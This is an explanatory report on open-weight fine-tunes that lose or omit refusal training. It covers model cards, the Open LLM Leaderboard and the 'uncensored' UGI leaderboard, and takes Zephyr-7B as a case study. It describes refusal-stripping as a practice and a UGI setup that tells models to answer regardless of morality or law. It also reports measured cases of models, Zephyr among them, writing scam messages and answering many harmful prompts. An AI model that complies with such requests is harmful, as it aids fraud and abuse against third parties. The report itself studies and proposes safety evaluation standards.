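# Publishing fine-tuned language models that drop or omit safety behavior: practice, evidence and proposed minimum standards

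## How fine-tunes are made and published, and where refusals come from

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma are among the best-known families. A person who downloads such a model can train it further on data they choose. The result is called a fine-tune, or derivative, and its maker can publish it on a model hub, a site that hosts models for download. Most companies that release chat models train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Many fine-tunes refuse less than the models they came from, sometimes because the publisher wanted that and sometimes because nobody checked for the change.

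The company Hugging Face runs the largest hub. It stores each model in a repository, which its *Hub documentation* describes as a version-controlled folder for all of a publisher's files. In late October 2026 its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models, including image and speech models. A large share of new uploads build on somebody else's work. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's summer report, reported 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with roughly 180 to 210 new repositories a day through July. The count had passed 170,000 by December, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

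### From base model to compressed copy

A typical language model on the hub begins as a base model. A company or research institute with a large computing budget trains it on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. If a user types a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions in the same style. Many developers publish the base model's weights as a separate release.

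The same developer then usually turns the base model into an instruct model, which follows instructions and holds a conversation, mainly using two techniques. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate good answers to a set of prompts, written by people or by another model, by adjusting its parameters until similar answers become likely. Preference tuning uses two answers to each prompt and a judgment about which is better, and trains the model to make answers like the better one more likely and answers like the worse one less likely. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) described the gain over imitation as learning "not just what to do but also what not to do" in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*.

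Preference tuning has two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate preference model (or reward model) to predict which answer raters would pick, then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), they train the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate preference model.

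Developers teach refusals with these same techniques. A supervised example can pair a request for a bomb recipe with a polite refusal, and a preference pair can mark the refusal as better than the recipe. If the data contain no such examples, training still produces a fluent assistant but doesn't teach it to refuse.

The next developer in the chain is often a hobbyist, a student or a small company. They download the base model or the instruct model and train it on something narrower, such as medical questions, fiction, code or a language that the original handles badly. This takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the base model. Some publish a full set of new weights. Others publish an adapter, a small file of adjustments that loads on top of the unchanged original, or a merge, which blends the weights of two or more existing models.

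The next step is quantization, which compresses the model by storing each parameter with fewer bits, so that it fits on a cheaper machine with some loss of accuracy. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* advises publishers to put quantized versions (for example in GGUF, a common file format) in a separate repository that links back to the original. The person who quantizes a model is often not the person who trained it. Unsloth, a community account that specializes in quantized and ready-to-train builds, is the third-largest source of derivatives on the hub, according to a count quoted by Constellation Research.

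These steps repeat and branch. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructs the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives, many by outside developers. Granite 3.1 had 18 direct children, of which five were fine-tunes and the rest were compressed copies. Only two of the fine-tunes had descendants, yet the tree was already five generations deep. Someone who downloads a model from the last generation depends on choices that several developers they don't know made in turn.

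The hub's trending list mixes all these generations. In late October 2026, Hugging Face listed DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with about 117,000 downloads. The same page listed a compressed copy from another group with 1.38 million downloads, and two more copies whose makers advertised in the names that they had removed the refusals.

### Helpful and harmless

The idea that an assistant should learn both to help and to avoid harm took its familiar form in 2021, when Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed that an aligned assistant be "helpful, honest, and harmless". Harmlessness includes refusal, so the assistant should politely decline when asked to aid in a dangerous act. Askell and colleagues also recognized that helpfulness to the user conflicts with harmlessness to others when the user wants help with something harmful.

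A few months later, in April 2022, the same company collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the two jobs it gave crowdworkers. In one, workers asked a model for help with any text task they liked and chose the better of two answers at each turn. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and chose the more harmful answer, which was then used as the example of what to avoid.

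Preference models trained mainly on one of these datasets did much worse than chance on the other. Since a model that ignored harm would be right about half the time, one trained for helpfulness must have scored the harmful answer higher more often than not, presumably because that answer complied more fully with the request. The assistants showed the same pattern: those trained only for helpfulness were far easier to coax into harmful responses. Training on both datasets produced assistants that were very helpful and much less harmful, and larger preference models handled the mixture better.

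So helpfulness and harmlessness do conflict, but developers don't have to choose between a useful model and one that refuses. Later work largely fits this conclusion. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models trained on helpful, harmless and mixed data, and found that the mixed models did not consistently come close to those trained on one kind of data. However, the harmlessness-trained models beat the helpfulness-trained ones on trick questions designed to catch imprecise answers that sound helpful. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) argues that the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness is not zero-sum.

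Publishers of fine-tunes can download helpfulness data separately from harmlessness data. When Bai and colleagues' paper appeared, Anthropic had released the helpfulness half of its data and promised to release the harmlessness half later, so anyone who trained on the released data at that point was training on helpfulness alone.

### Omission, erosion and stripping

A fine-tune can end up without refusals in three ways.

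- **Omission:** the publisher starts from a base model and trains it on data with few or no refusals, so the fine-tune never learns them.
- **Erosion:** the publisher starts from an instruct model that does refuse, and further training on something else wears the habit away. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* cites a 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning weakened harmlessness even though nobody intended it.
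- **Stripping:** the publisher sets out to remove refusals from a model that has them, and usually says so, often with the word "uncensored" in the name.

Omission and erosion can happen without the publisher's knowledge, because publishers can train a model without checking its refusals, but stripping is always deliberate. A publisher who deletes every refusal from a dataset and then trains a base model on the rest falls between these categories. This is omission, since the model never learned to refuse, but it is as deliberate as stripping. All of these cases look the same from outside, and telling them apart requires knowledge of the parent model and the training data.

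A fine-tune that omits safety training may still refuse some harmful requests, because base models do too. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that base models refused 48% of harmful requests when prompted as assistants, against 90% for chat models. One possible reason is that recent web text contains a lot of chatbot output, including refusals. An older base model, Pythia 12B, refused only 13%, according to a comment under the post, but the comparison is loose because the model also produced a lot of nonsense. Some researchers now add refusals during pretraining on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* describes adding synthetic refusals and rewritten unsafe text to the pretraining data, among other measures, which cut the success rate of attacks on standard safety tests from 38.8% to 8.4%. This is still unusual. Most models learn to refuse mainly during assistant training,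 and a fine-tune that skips it starts with a weak and inconsistent tendency to refuse.

### Two measures

To measure how often a model refuses, an evaluator sends it a fixed list of harmful requests, and a person or another model judges each reply. The harmful compliance rate is the share of requests the model answers instead of refusing. Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) built a test of this kind, SimpleSafetyTests, from 100 prompts in five areas of harm, and ran it on 11 open models and four closed ones.

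A model should refuse every prompt on that list in nearly all settings, so a program that replied "I can't help with that" to every message would score perfectly. Detecting that failure requires a list of harmless requests, preferably including some that look alarming, such as how to blow up a photo to poster size. A model's over-refusal rate is the share of these harmless requests that it refuses.

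Here are two invented models, each tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests:

| | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3% | 40% |
| Model B | 65% | 1% |

Model A is the clear winner if the test covers only harmful requests, but such a test doesn't count the 40 people in 100 whom the model needlessly turns away. Model B looks excellent on harmless requests, so its publisher could truthfully advertise "almost no needless refusals" without mentioning the 65% result on harmful ones.

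Over-refusal is a fault, and developers of safety training have treated it as one from early on. Bai and colleagues warned that too much focus on avoiding harm yields "safe" answers that do not meet the user's need. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) checked for the problem by counting refusals on ordinary factual questions, and attributes overly conservative answers to training that pushes too hard on harmlessness. But refusals of harmless and harmful requests need not rise and fall together. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, base models and chat models both refused 3% of harmless requests, while base models failed to refuse 52% of harmful requests and chat models only 10%. A publisher can reduce needless refusals without having to accept more harmful answers, but only testing both kinds of request can show whether that happened.

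### The model card, and whose model it describes

Such numbers belong in the model card, the documentation page that appears when a visitor opens a model's repository. The card is a text file named README.md with a block of metadata at the top. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a card should describe the model, its intended uses and limitations (including biases and ethical considerations), the training setup, the datasets and the evaluation results.

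Hugging Face recommends model cards but does not require them. Its *LLM Course documentation* states that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models", and that a publisher who writes one need not fill in every section. Its *Annotated Model Card Template* labels even the line that names the parent model "optional". The release checklist includes documenting known limitations and biases, but it has no item for refusals or for tests on harmful requests.

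Publishers can record a model's parent in a metadata field called base_model. The hub then displays the parent and classes the new model as a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy. The field's name is misleading, because the parent may well be an instruct model or someone else's fine-tune rather than a base model. A reader trying to tell omission from erosion has to follow the link to see what kind of model the parent is.

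Model cards also get shorter from parent model to derivative. Laufer and colleagues found a card on 67% of the models in their snapshot. Where a parent and its derivative both had one, the parent's was about twice as long on average. Around 30% of derivatives had cards whose wording marked them as automatically generated.

A longer model card is not necessarily better, because the easiest way to produce one is to copy the parent model's. For example, a developer might test an instruct model, find that it refuses 95% of harmful requests, and report that on the card. A hobbyist then trains the model further on mathematics problems, weakens some of its refusals without noticing, and uploads the result with the original card. The 95% figure was accurate for the developer's model but was never measured on the hobbyist's. Copying the card is easier to justify for a compressed version, which approximates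 the same model, though Hugging Face advises publishers to document differences in performance there too.

Model cards often leave out the model's direct parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined more than 800,000 models on the hub and found that about 60% had no card or a card with nothing useful about the model's origins. From a hand check of 500 cards, the study estimated that fewer than half of the rest identified the direct parent. Many described the model at the root of the tree instead. If the omitted parent was a fine-tune that had lost its refusals, a reader could not learn that from the card. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, warn that safety properties do not automatically transfer to derivatives. They propose that publishers be allowed to refer to the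 original model's safety documentation but not copy it verbatim, and that they rerun the safety tests after any significant change.

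## The Open LLM Leaderboard: what it scored and what it left out

From 2023 to 2025 Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models by their average score on a fixed set of benchmarks. None of the benchmarks tested whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model that stopped refusing them after fine-tuning could therefore rank as high as one that still refused.

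The project started when a team at the company tried to reproduce the published results of several models and found it nearly impossible. Developers gave scores without the code behind them, and mostly with prompts or settings that suited their own model, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. The team decided to put the same questions to every model in the same order. It ran the tests on spare capacity in the company's computing cluster, with open-source software from the non-profit EleutherAI, as described in Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*

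Anyone could submit a model, and by June 2024 the team had evaluated more than 7,500. The final count was over 11,000, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page, which now lists the leaderboard among its archived projects.

### What earned points

The leaderboard opened with four multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. Its maintainer, Clémentine Fourrier, described them as "mostly knowledge and some reasoning" in *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (clefourrier, 2023). That update added three more tests and re-ran over 2,000 models on them, which took a year of GPU time. One of the three, a reading test called DROP, turned out to have faulty scoring and is missing from the archived results. Hugging Face replaced all the tests in June 2024.

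| | First version | Second version (from June 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, ARC | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
| Reasoning | HellaSwag, WinoGrande | BBH, MuSR |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | MATH (hardest questions only) |
| Other | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | IFEval (obeying explicit instructions, such as including a keyword) |

Refusals could not affect most of these scores, because a typical multiple-choice test does not have the model write a reply. The software feeds in the question, reads the probability that the model assigns to each listed answer, and marks the model right if the correct answer is the most likely. A model that would decline the question in conversation is still scored, because a refusal is not one of the listed answers.

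TruthfulQA was the leaderboard benchmark that came closest to measuring safety. Its questions, such as "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?", invite popular falsehoods, and a model scored higher the more probability it gave to true answers relative to false ones. This is a reasonable test of one kind of honesty, but it has little to do with harmlessness, since correct instructions for making a weapon are also truthful. The leaderboard's second version dropped TruthfulQA and added nothing similar.

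Hugging Face gave three reasons for the change. Models had reached human level on several of the old tests, some had apparently trained on the test questions, and some of the questions were wrong. It also changed the arithmetic. The new leaderboard rescaled each score so that random guessing earned 0 and a perfect result earned 100:

normalized score = 100 × (raw score − score from guessing) ÷ (100 − score from guessing)

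On a test with two options per question, a raw score of 75 is normalized to 50. The leaderboard then averaged the six normalized scores with equal weight. According to press coverage in *Challenging Human-Level Models*, some models moved as many as 59 places.

### Why a high rank was worth having

A hobbyist with one graphics card could fine-tune a seven-billion-parameter model over a weekend, submit it, and have a well-known company test it on the company's own hardware. Many people saw the models that did well. The leaderboard had more than two million unique visitors in the ten months before June 2024, and about 300,000 people used it each month. *Open-LLM performances are plateauing, let's make it steep again* (Fourrier, Habib and colleagues, 2024), a draft of the relaunch announcement, listed "earning public recognition for their work" among the reasons people came. A start-up could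 also benefit financially. Reiter (2025) argues that leaderboard positions are worth real money, especially from investors.

Suppose a hobbyist has a fixed amount of time and data. Adding mathematics problems might raise the model's GSM8K score. Adding examples of refusals raises no score on the leaderboard and takes effort away from mathematics. Deleting refusals from the dataset doesn't lower any score either. The ranking therefore gave publishers no reason to check whether their models still refused harmful requests, even if nobody at Hugging Face favored uncensored models.

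Assistant training could even lower a model's score. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 4.92 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while its base model scored 19.67. Hugging Face wondered whether Meta's extensive instruction tuning had damaged the model's expert knowledge. It also found that chat versions sometimes did much worse than their base models at mathematics, apparently because they had become too wordy. Neither finding shows that refusal training caused the lower scores, but a publisher seeking a high rank had some reason to be wary of copying the big developers' training recipes in full.

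Refusals could lower scores more directly on chat benchmarks, which publishers often quoted alongside their leaderboard average. The standard one in 2023 was MT-Bench (Zheng et al., 2023). It has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, role-play, coding and mathematics, and each question has a follow-up, so a model gives 160 answers. A stronger model, originally GPT-4, acts as the judge and rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the final score is the average. The judge's instructions list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, and don't mention harm.

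The questions are ordinary, and a model should refuse almost none of them. A cautious model might still refuse a few. One role-play question asks the model to act as a doctor and propose treatments, and a model that habitually declines to give medical advice could easily lose marks there. If ten of the 160 answers are refusals that score 1 where real answers would have scored 8, the average falls by 0.44 points, which could separate neighboring models. A model that refuses every dangerous request gains no points to offset that loss. The Zephyr-7B team filtered refusals out of its training data and got a higher chat score.

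RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* places MT-Bench among evaluations that imitated preference training, with a model as the judge. In an interview with Latent Space, Fourrier advised asking a judge model to rank answers instead of scoring them, because models are not trained to give scores. Fourrier and colleagues considered MT-Bench for the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard but left it out. They explained that computing power was limited and that they had avoided every benchmark that needs a second model as judge. The same rule would have excluded most tests of refusal, which need a judge to read the replies.

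### Merging, contamination and flags

People soon found ways to climb the ranking without building a better model. Merging took the least computing, since it needs no training. Some entries had gone through more than 20 successive steps of fine-tuning and merging. Merging models chosen for their scores on a benchmark tends to produce a model that does well on the same benchmark, and Fourrier and colleagues suspected that such gains were often unrelated to quality in real use. Hugging Face also warned users of this in its *FAQ* for the leaderboard.

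By early 2024 the margins at the top were tiny. Hugging Face's chart of record scores shows that LogoS-7Bx2-MoE-13B-v0.2, whose name indicates a combination of two seven-billion-parameter models, raised the WinoGrande record from 88.24 to 88.4.

Contamination, which means training on the test questions or something close to them, changed scores much more. The first version averaged six benchmarks, so a model that went from 50 to 80 on TruthfulQA alone gained five points overall. Publishers could release a contaminated model without knowing it. The maker of LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO, which had reached first place, had trained it on Nectar, a public preference dataset in which users reported finding TruthfulQA questions. Another publisher merged that model into trinity-v1, and a third built go-bruins-v2.1 on top of trinity-v1, which could have been done without ever opening Nectar. Fourrier and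 colleagues confirmed the general pattern, which they said had occurred several times with TruthfulQA and GSM8K. They also noted that parent models sometimes disappeared from the hub, leaving no record of what went into them.

Hugging Face responded by flagging entries with unfair results, such as models that had been trained on test data or copied from another model without credit. Publishers could contest a flag in a public discussion. The Hugging Face archive of results has a column for flags and another for merges. The company's rules, which it enforced with considerable help from volunteers, protected the accuracy of the ranking and did not treat a model's loss of refusals as cheating.

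Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard* rejected the research firm SemiAnalysis's charge that Hugging Face was misleading open-source developers. The abuses were visible largely because Hugging Face published every result.

### What replaced it

In March 2025 burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead". burtenshaw gave no reason for the closure but welcomed an end to "leaning on a single company to evaluate all LLMs", and recommended several specialized rankings instead, including Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, and GAIA, which tests agents. One hobbyist complained in the comments that developers like him no longer had a leaderboard where they could "compete with other models".

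Hugging Face's current system for reporting benchmark scores dates from February 2026. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes it as decentralized. A benchmark's dataset page now hosts its own leaderboard, which collects scores from model repositories across the hub. The scores are stored in small files in each repository and also appear on the model card. Anyone can submit a score for anyone's model, and the hub labels it as a community result. A badge marks verified results.

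This could help readers learn whether a fine-tune still refuses, because an outsider could test the model and attach the result to the publisher's page. But Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) states that model authors can close a submission and hide the result, so a publisher could remove an embarrassing score. The hub also collects scores only for benchmarks on an official list. Hugging Face's *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026* (2026) covers 11 of them, sorted into mathematics, knowledge, coding, vision, agents and language, with no safety category. The owner of a refusal test can apply to join the list, however, so adding one would not require a new system.

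### Rankings that do count refusals

A few leaderboards do score refusals, but they differ on whether refusing raises or lowers a model's score. The UGI (Uncensored General Intelligence) leaderboard, run by a hub user called DontPlanToEnd, rewards answering. It is still active and has about 1,800 likes on the hub, compared with 13,000 for the old Open LLM Leaderboard. Recent requests for testing include a version of Google's Gemma 4 labeled "OBLITERATED".

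One published version of the UGI rules uses about 65 questions on five subjects that models commonly refuse to discuss: frowned-upon activities, obscure parts of the internet, uncomfortable statistics, offensive writing and political controversy. The UGI score is the average across the five and counts both willingness to answer and accuracy. A second score, W/10, measures only willingness and falls when a model refuses or adds an ethical disclaimer. The maintainer first instructs every model to answer regardless of morality or law, to learn how uncensored it can be when asked. RefusalBench, from the makers of the Hermes models, also gives credit for answering.

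Safety leaderboards rank safer models higher. The LLM Safety Leaderboard, launched on the hub in early 2024, scores models from 0 to 100 on eight aspects of trustworthiness, such as toxicity, privacy and fairness, and ranks them by their average score. A newer design tests models over whole conversations. An AI agent plays the user and applies pressure, for instance by moving gradually from innocent requests to harmful ones, and a judge model rates the outcome from 1 to 5.

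A high UGI score differs from a high harmful compliance rate because many of the UGI questions concern crude jokes or touchy politics, where many people would call a refusal over-refusal. The leaderboard's headline number combines these questions with dangerous ones, so a publisher who wants to rank higher does best by removing refusals of every kind.

### Would a safety column have helped?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) reduced each model's results on capability benchmarks to a single number, then checked how closely scores on various safety benchmarks followed it. Many, including TruthfulQA, followed it closely. Adding a safety score based on these benchmarks to the general rankings would mostly repeat what the rankings already show, and would let developers present general capability gains as progress in safety.

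The objection is much weaker against a plain count of refusals, especially for fine-tunes. Two derivatives of the same parent can be about equally capable and still differ enormously in what they refuse. Chat models refuse far more harmful requests than base models do, yet a chat model can score lower than its base model on a test of knowledge, as Llama 3 did on GPQA. Before adding a refusal test, a hub could apply Ren and colleagues' method by running the test on several hundred existing fine-tunes and checking whether the results merely track the capability average.

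Gaming is probably the harder problem. Even if the column counted over-refusal alongside harmful compliance, publishers would train on the questions, knowingly or not, as they did with TruthfulQA. The UGI maintainer keeps the questions private for this reason. Hugging Face's current system, by contrast, calls for a public specification for each benchmark so that anyone can reproduce a score. GPQA is a partial compromise, because people must request access to the questions and are asked not to reprint examples. That keeps the questions off the open web, but it wouldn't stop a determined publisher from training on them.

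## Zephyr-7B: a higher chat score after refusals were filtered out

In October 2023 Hugging Face, whose leaderboard ranked other people's models, released a chat model of its own, Zephyr-7B-β, the successor to Zephyr-7B-α. The company reported on the *zephyr-7b-beta* model card that removing the "in-built alignment" of the training data had raised the model's MT-Bench score and made it more helpful. It added that the model was therefore likely to "generate problematic text when prompted to do so".

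The team called itself H4, for "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy", and included Clémentine Fourrier, the leaderboard's maintainer.

### The recipe

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) tried to train a small model to do what users want without paying people to write or rate answers. They started from Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter base model from Mistral AI, so Zephyr's refusals could come only from Mistral's pretraining data or from the two datasets that Hugging Face added. According to the European Open Source AI Index, Mistral has disclosed nothing about the pretraining data.

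The first dataset was UltraChat, which contains 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo. The team filtered it and ran one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the result.

The second was UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, rated by GPT-4. For every prompt, the team marked the answer with the highest average rating as the better one and picked one of the other three at random as the worse one. They then ran three passes of DPO on these pairs. A typical training run took two to four hours on 16 data-center GPUs.

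For each pair, DPO adjusts the model to increase this quantity:

log σ( β × log[ p(better) ÷ p₀(better) ] − β × log[ p(worse) ÷ p₀(worse) ] )

p is the probability the model in training gives to an answer, and p₀ is the probability the model gave it after the supervised stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which the team set to 0.1, controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. The quantity grows as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

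### What the filters removed

Tunstall and colleagues first trained the model on all of UltraChat. The resulting model got capitalization wrong and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. They then fixed the capitalization in the data, which was wrong in about 5% of the dataset, and applied several filters to favor helpfulness and remove the unwanted replies. About 200,000 examples remained.

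That cut removed roughly six in seven conversations. The team did not report how many each filter removed. Part of the cut probably had another purpose, such as shortening training, because it seems unlikely that so many conversations contained a needless disclaimer.

The one phrase that Tunstall and colleagues quote is a disclaimer, not a refusal of a harmful request. A filter for such phrases would probably also catch many real refusals, because chatbots used similar wording for both. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes a common automatic test that counts a reply as a refusal if it contains "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". There is no record of how many refusals of harmful requests the team deleted, or whether it looked for them specifically.

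The model card's account is broader in two ways. "In-built alignment" suggests all the cautious habits that the data had inherited from ChatGPT, and the card refers to removing it from "these datasets". Tunstall and colleagues describe filters only for UltraChat. For UltraFeedback, they describe how they chose the pairs but don't mention searching for refusals. Further down, the card also calls only UltraChat "filtered", so the documented filtering belongs to the supervised stage.

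### A high score and a missing comparison

Zephyr-7B-β scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, the highest of any chat model of its size at the time.

| Model | Parameters | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Xwin-LM v0.1 | 7B | 6.19 |
| Mistral-Instruct v0.1 | 7B | 6.84 |
| Llama2-Chat | 70B | 6.86 |
| Zephyr-7B-α | 7B | 6.88 |
| Vicuna v1.3 | 33B | 7.12 |
| **Zephyr-7B-β** | **7B** | **7.34** |
| WizardLM v1.0 | 70B | 7.71 |
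| GPT-3.5-turbo | not public | 7.94 |
| Claude 2 | not public | 8.06 |
| GPT-4 | not public | 8.99 |

In its headline result, Zephyr-7B beat Llama2-Chat, a model ten times as large that Meta had tuned on a great deal of human feedback. This result should be discounted somewhat because GPT-4 judged the test and had also rated Zephyr's preference data. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is known to favor models distilled from it.

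The team ran several ablations, which are experiments that change one part of a recipe to see what it contributes. None of them compared filtered with unfiltered data, so they don't show how much of the score came from the filtering. DPO without the supervised stage scored 4.76, supervised training alone scored 6.64, and supervised training followed by one pass of DPO scored 7.00. Other runs varied the number of passes. These results support the use of preference tuning.

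The team's first attempt produced a model trained on unfiltered UltraChat, but the team published no score for it. That score would not have isolated the effect of refusals, because the filtered dataset was also far smaller and had better capitalization. A clean test would train two models on equally large datasets that differ only in whether they contain refusals and disclaimers. Without such a test, only the team's own statement supports the claim that removing the alignment improved the score.

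The claim is plausible, since a judge would surely mark down an answer about car cleaning that starts by regretting a lack of personal experience. But that kind of gain comes from dropping needless disclaimers. MT-Bench contains almost no requests that a model should refuse, so its results give no reason to think that refusing dangerous requests had lowered Zephyr's score.

### What a reader could learn from the card

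A careful reader of the model card can tell that Zephyr lacks ordinary safety training. The card names the base model, links to the datasets, and has warnings in the opening paragraph and under limitations. In the limitations section, Hugging Face wrote that it had not aligned Zephyr to human preferences for safety and that the model lacked the response filtering that ChatGPT has.

The card reports no measured rates for harmful requests. "Problematic text" could mean a crude joke or instructions for a bomb, and "likely" could mean one request in ten or nine in ten. The card includes 58 rows of training metrics, one for every hundred steps, and the result of a test with 100 harmful prompts would have needed only one more row.

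Tunstall and colleagues also acknowledged the gap. They wrote that their work "does not consider safety considerations", explained that suitable synthetic data would be harder to produce, and left the problem for later. They printed a few answers to dubious prompts. When asked for a scam text message, both the supervised-only model and the version with DPO wrote one. The DPO version added that the message was for educational purposes, but its answer would still count as compliance under the rules of Xie and colleagues' test. Tunstall and colleagues thought adding examples of attempted misuse to the DPO stage would probably help.

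Despite the warning, Hugging Face released Zephyr under the MIT license, which allows almost any use, including in commercial products. Some copies of the model card also advise that the model "should only be used for educational and research purposes", a limit the license does not contain. Two versions of Hugging Face's own card lack that clause. Both also list leaderboard results that are missing from a copy with the clause, so the company probably removed the clause after other people had copied the card.

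### Copies of the warning

The hub user mlabonne published a compressed version, *zephyr-7b-beta-5.0bpw-exl2*, with the original card unchanged, including the warning and the education-and-research clause. The card still gives the original model's score of 7.34, and its text doesn't mention compression. The hub lists the copy's parent as Mistral-7B, the model named in the original's metadata, so the copy's recorded ancestry omits Zephyr.

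The warning also reached people who never visited the hub. The hosting company Replicate offered Zephyr to its customers using a compressed copy made by another hub user, TheBloke. Replicate's *zephyr 7b beta* page repeats the warning, including the clause, and links to the full card. By then the model had passed from Mistral to Hugging Face to TheBloke to Replicate.

Other copies are more confusing because it is unclear whether they are Zephyr's weights under a new name or the product of further training. An upload named test_5 has the text of the *Model Card for Zephyr 7B β*, including a hidden comment, which Hugging Face had also left in its own card, telling the publisher to proofread the card and then delete the comment. The site AlphaNeural lists a model called *zhyper gpt* under Zephyr's description, again with the warning. If somebody trained the weights further, the scores no longer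 apply, but the copied warning at least makes users more careful.

The warning is missing from the model card for *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, a closely related adapter trained on the same preference data as Zephyr. The alignment-handbook account, which shares its name with Hugging Face's public code for training Zephyr, published the adapter. Its card has "More information needed" under the model description, under intended uses and limitations, and under training data. Unlike a warning, which a person has to write, the details the card does give can be filled in automatically by training software: the learning rate, the batch size and nine rows of training metrics.

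### How Zephyr did on outside safety tests

Researchers outside the company measured the first rates of unsafe answers within weeks. Vidgen and colleagues included both Zephyr models in a test of 100 plainly harmful prompts. Three trained annotators labeled each answer, and the majority label was used. Zephyr-7B-β gave unsafe answers to 36 of the prompts. Its rate was highest for scams and fraud, at 55%, and was 30% even in both the child abuse category and the suicide and self-harm category. Mistral's own instruct model, built on the same base, gave unsafe answers to 49% of the prompts, while the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave none.

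Adding a short instruction to avoid harmful content before each prompt cut Zephyr-7B-β's rate from 36% to 17%. The model card's sample code shows how to add an instruction, with an example that tells Zephyr to talk like a pirate. It would have been useful for the card to recommend the safety instruction too.

The gap between the two Zephyrs is more surprising, because the α version gave only 9 unsafe answers. Hugging Face made the same claim about removing the in-built alignment in its *Model Card for Zephyr 7B Alpha*, so that step alone can't easily explain β's rate. Vidgen and colleagues note that the two versions share a base model and datasets but differ in training details. The α version had one pass of DPO and β had three. The extra passes may have reduced refusals while raising the chat score, but two models are too few to establish that, and Hugging Face describes the α version's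 data only as "a variant" of UltraChat.

The exact figure of 36% also depends on the setup. Vidgen and colleagues ran the open models through Replicate, so they may have tested the compressed copy. They also labeled each prompt "USER" instead of using Zephyr's chat format. Xie and colleagues found that leaving out a model's proper format raised harmful compliance by 8 to 30 percentage points for Llama 2 and Gemma, but hardly at all for Llama 3.

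A much larger test, *ALERT* (2024), gave similar results. It scores each model by the percentage of its answers that are safe. Zephyr scored 77.86, Mistral 75.45 and Llama 2 99.98. Zephyr and Mistral both fall into the benchmark's "highly unsafe" band, which covers any model with more than 10% unsafe answers. According to *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (2024), the full set has about 45,000 prompts in 32 subcategories of harm, and 31,000 of the prompts use tricks meant to get around refusals.

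Xie and colleagues tested 56 models on 440 unsafe instructions, ten in each of 44 categories. Models refused most often in three categories: harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes. On average, they complied with 9% to 11% of those requests. Zephyr-7B-β and an early Mistral instruct model complied with every request in these three categories.

Zephyr was thus about as compliant as Mistral's own instruct model, which its developer described as a quick demonstration without any moderation mechanisms. That fits a model that never learned to refuse much. It is also harder to attribute Zephyr's results to the filters, since another fine-tune of the same base did as badly or worse without Hugging Face's recipe.

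Zephyr's leaderboard results did not reflect any of this. On TruthfulQA, the benchmark closest to a safety test in the original ranking, Zephyr scored 57.44 and Llama2-Chat-70B scored 44.92, even though the Llama model complied with only 12% of the unsafe instructions in Xie and colleagues' test.

More recent models of Zephyr's size vary widely in how often they answer harmful requests. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found almost no correlation between harmful compliance and over-refusal. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 0.16% of harmful requests and refused 0.80% of harmless ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused fewer harmless requests, 0.26%, but answered 29.71% of harmful ones. These figures come from different prompts and a different judge, so they are not directly comparable with Zephyr's.

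## UltraFeedback: how helpfulness-only preference data changes refusals

Hugging Face took Zephyr's preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that researchers at Tsinghua University and several partner institutions released in 2023. Its ratings cover helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but not harmlessness. Researchers still use it for preference tuning. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), for example, trained Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters on it. Its measured effect on refusals varies between experiments. In one, a small model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32 percentage points after training on UltraFeedback, while in another, a larger model's safety score barely changed.

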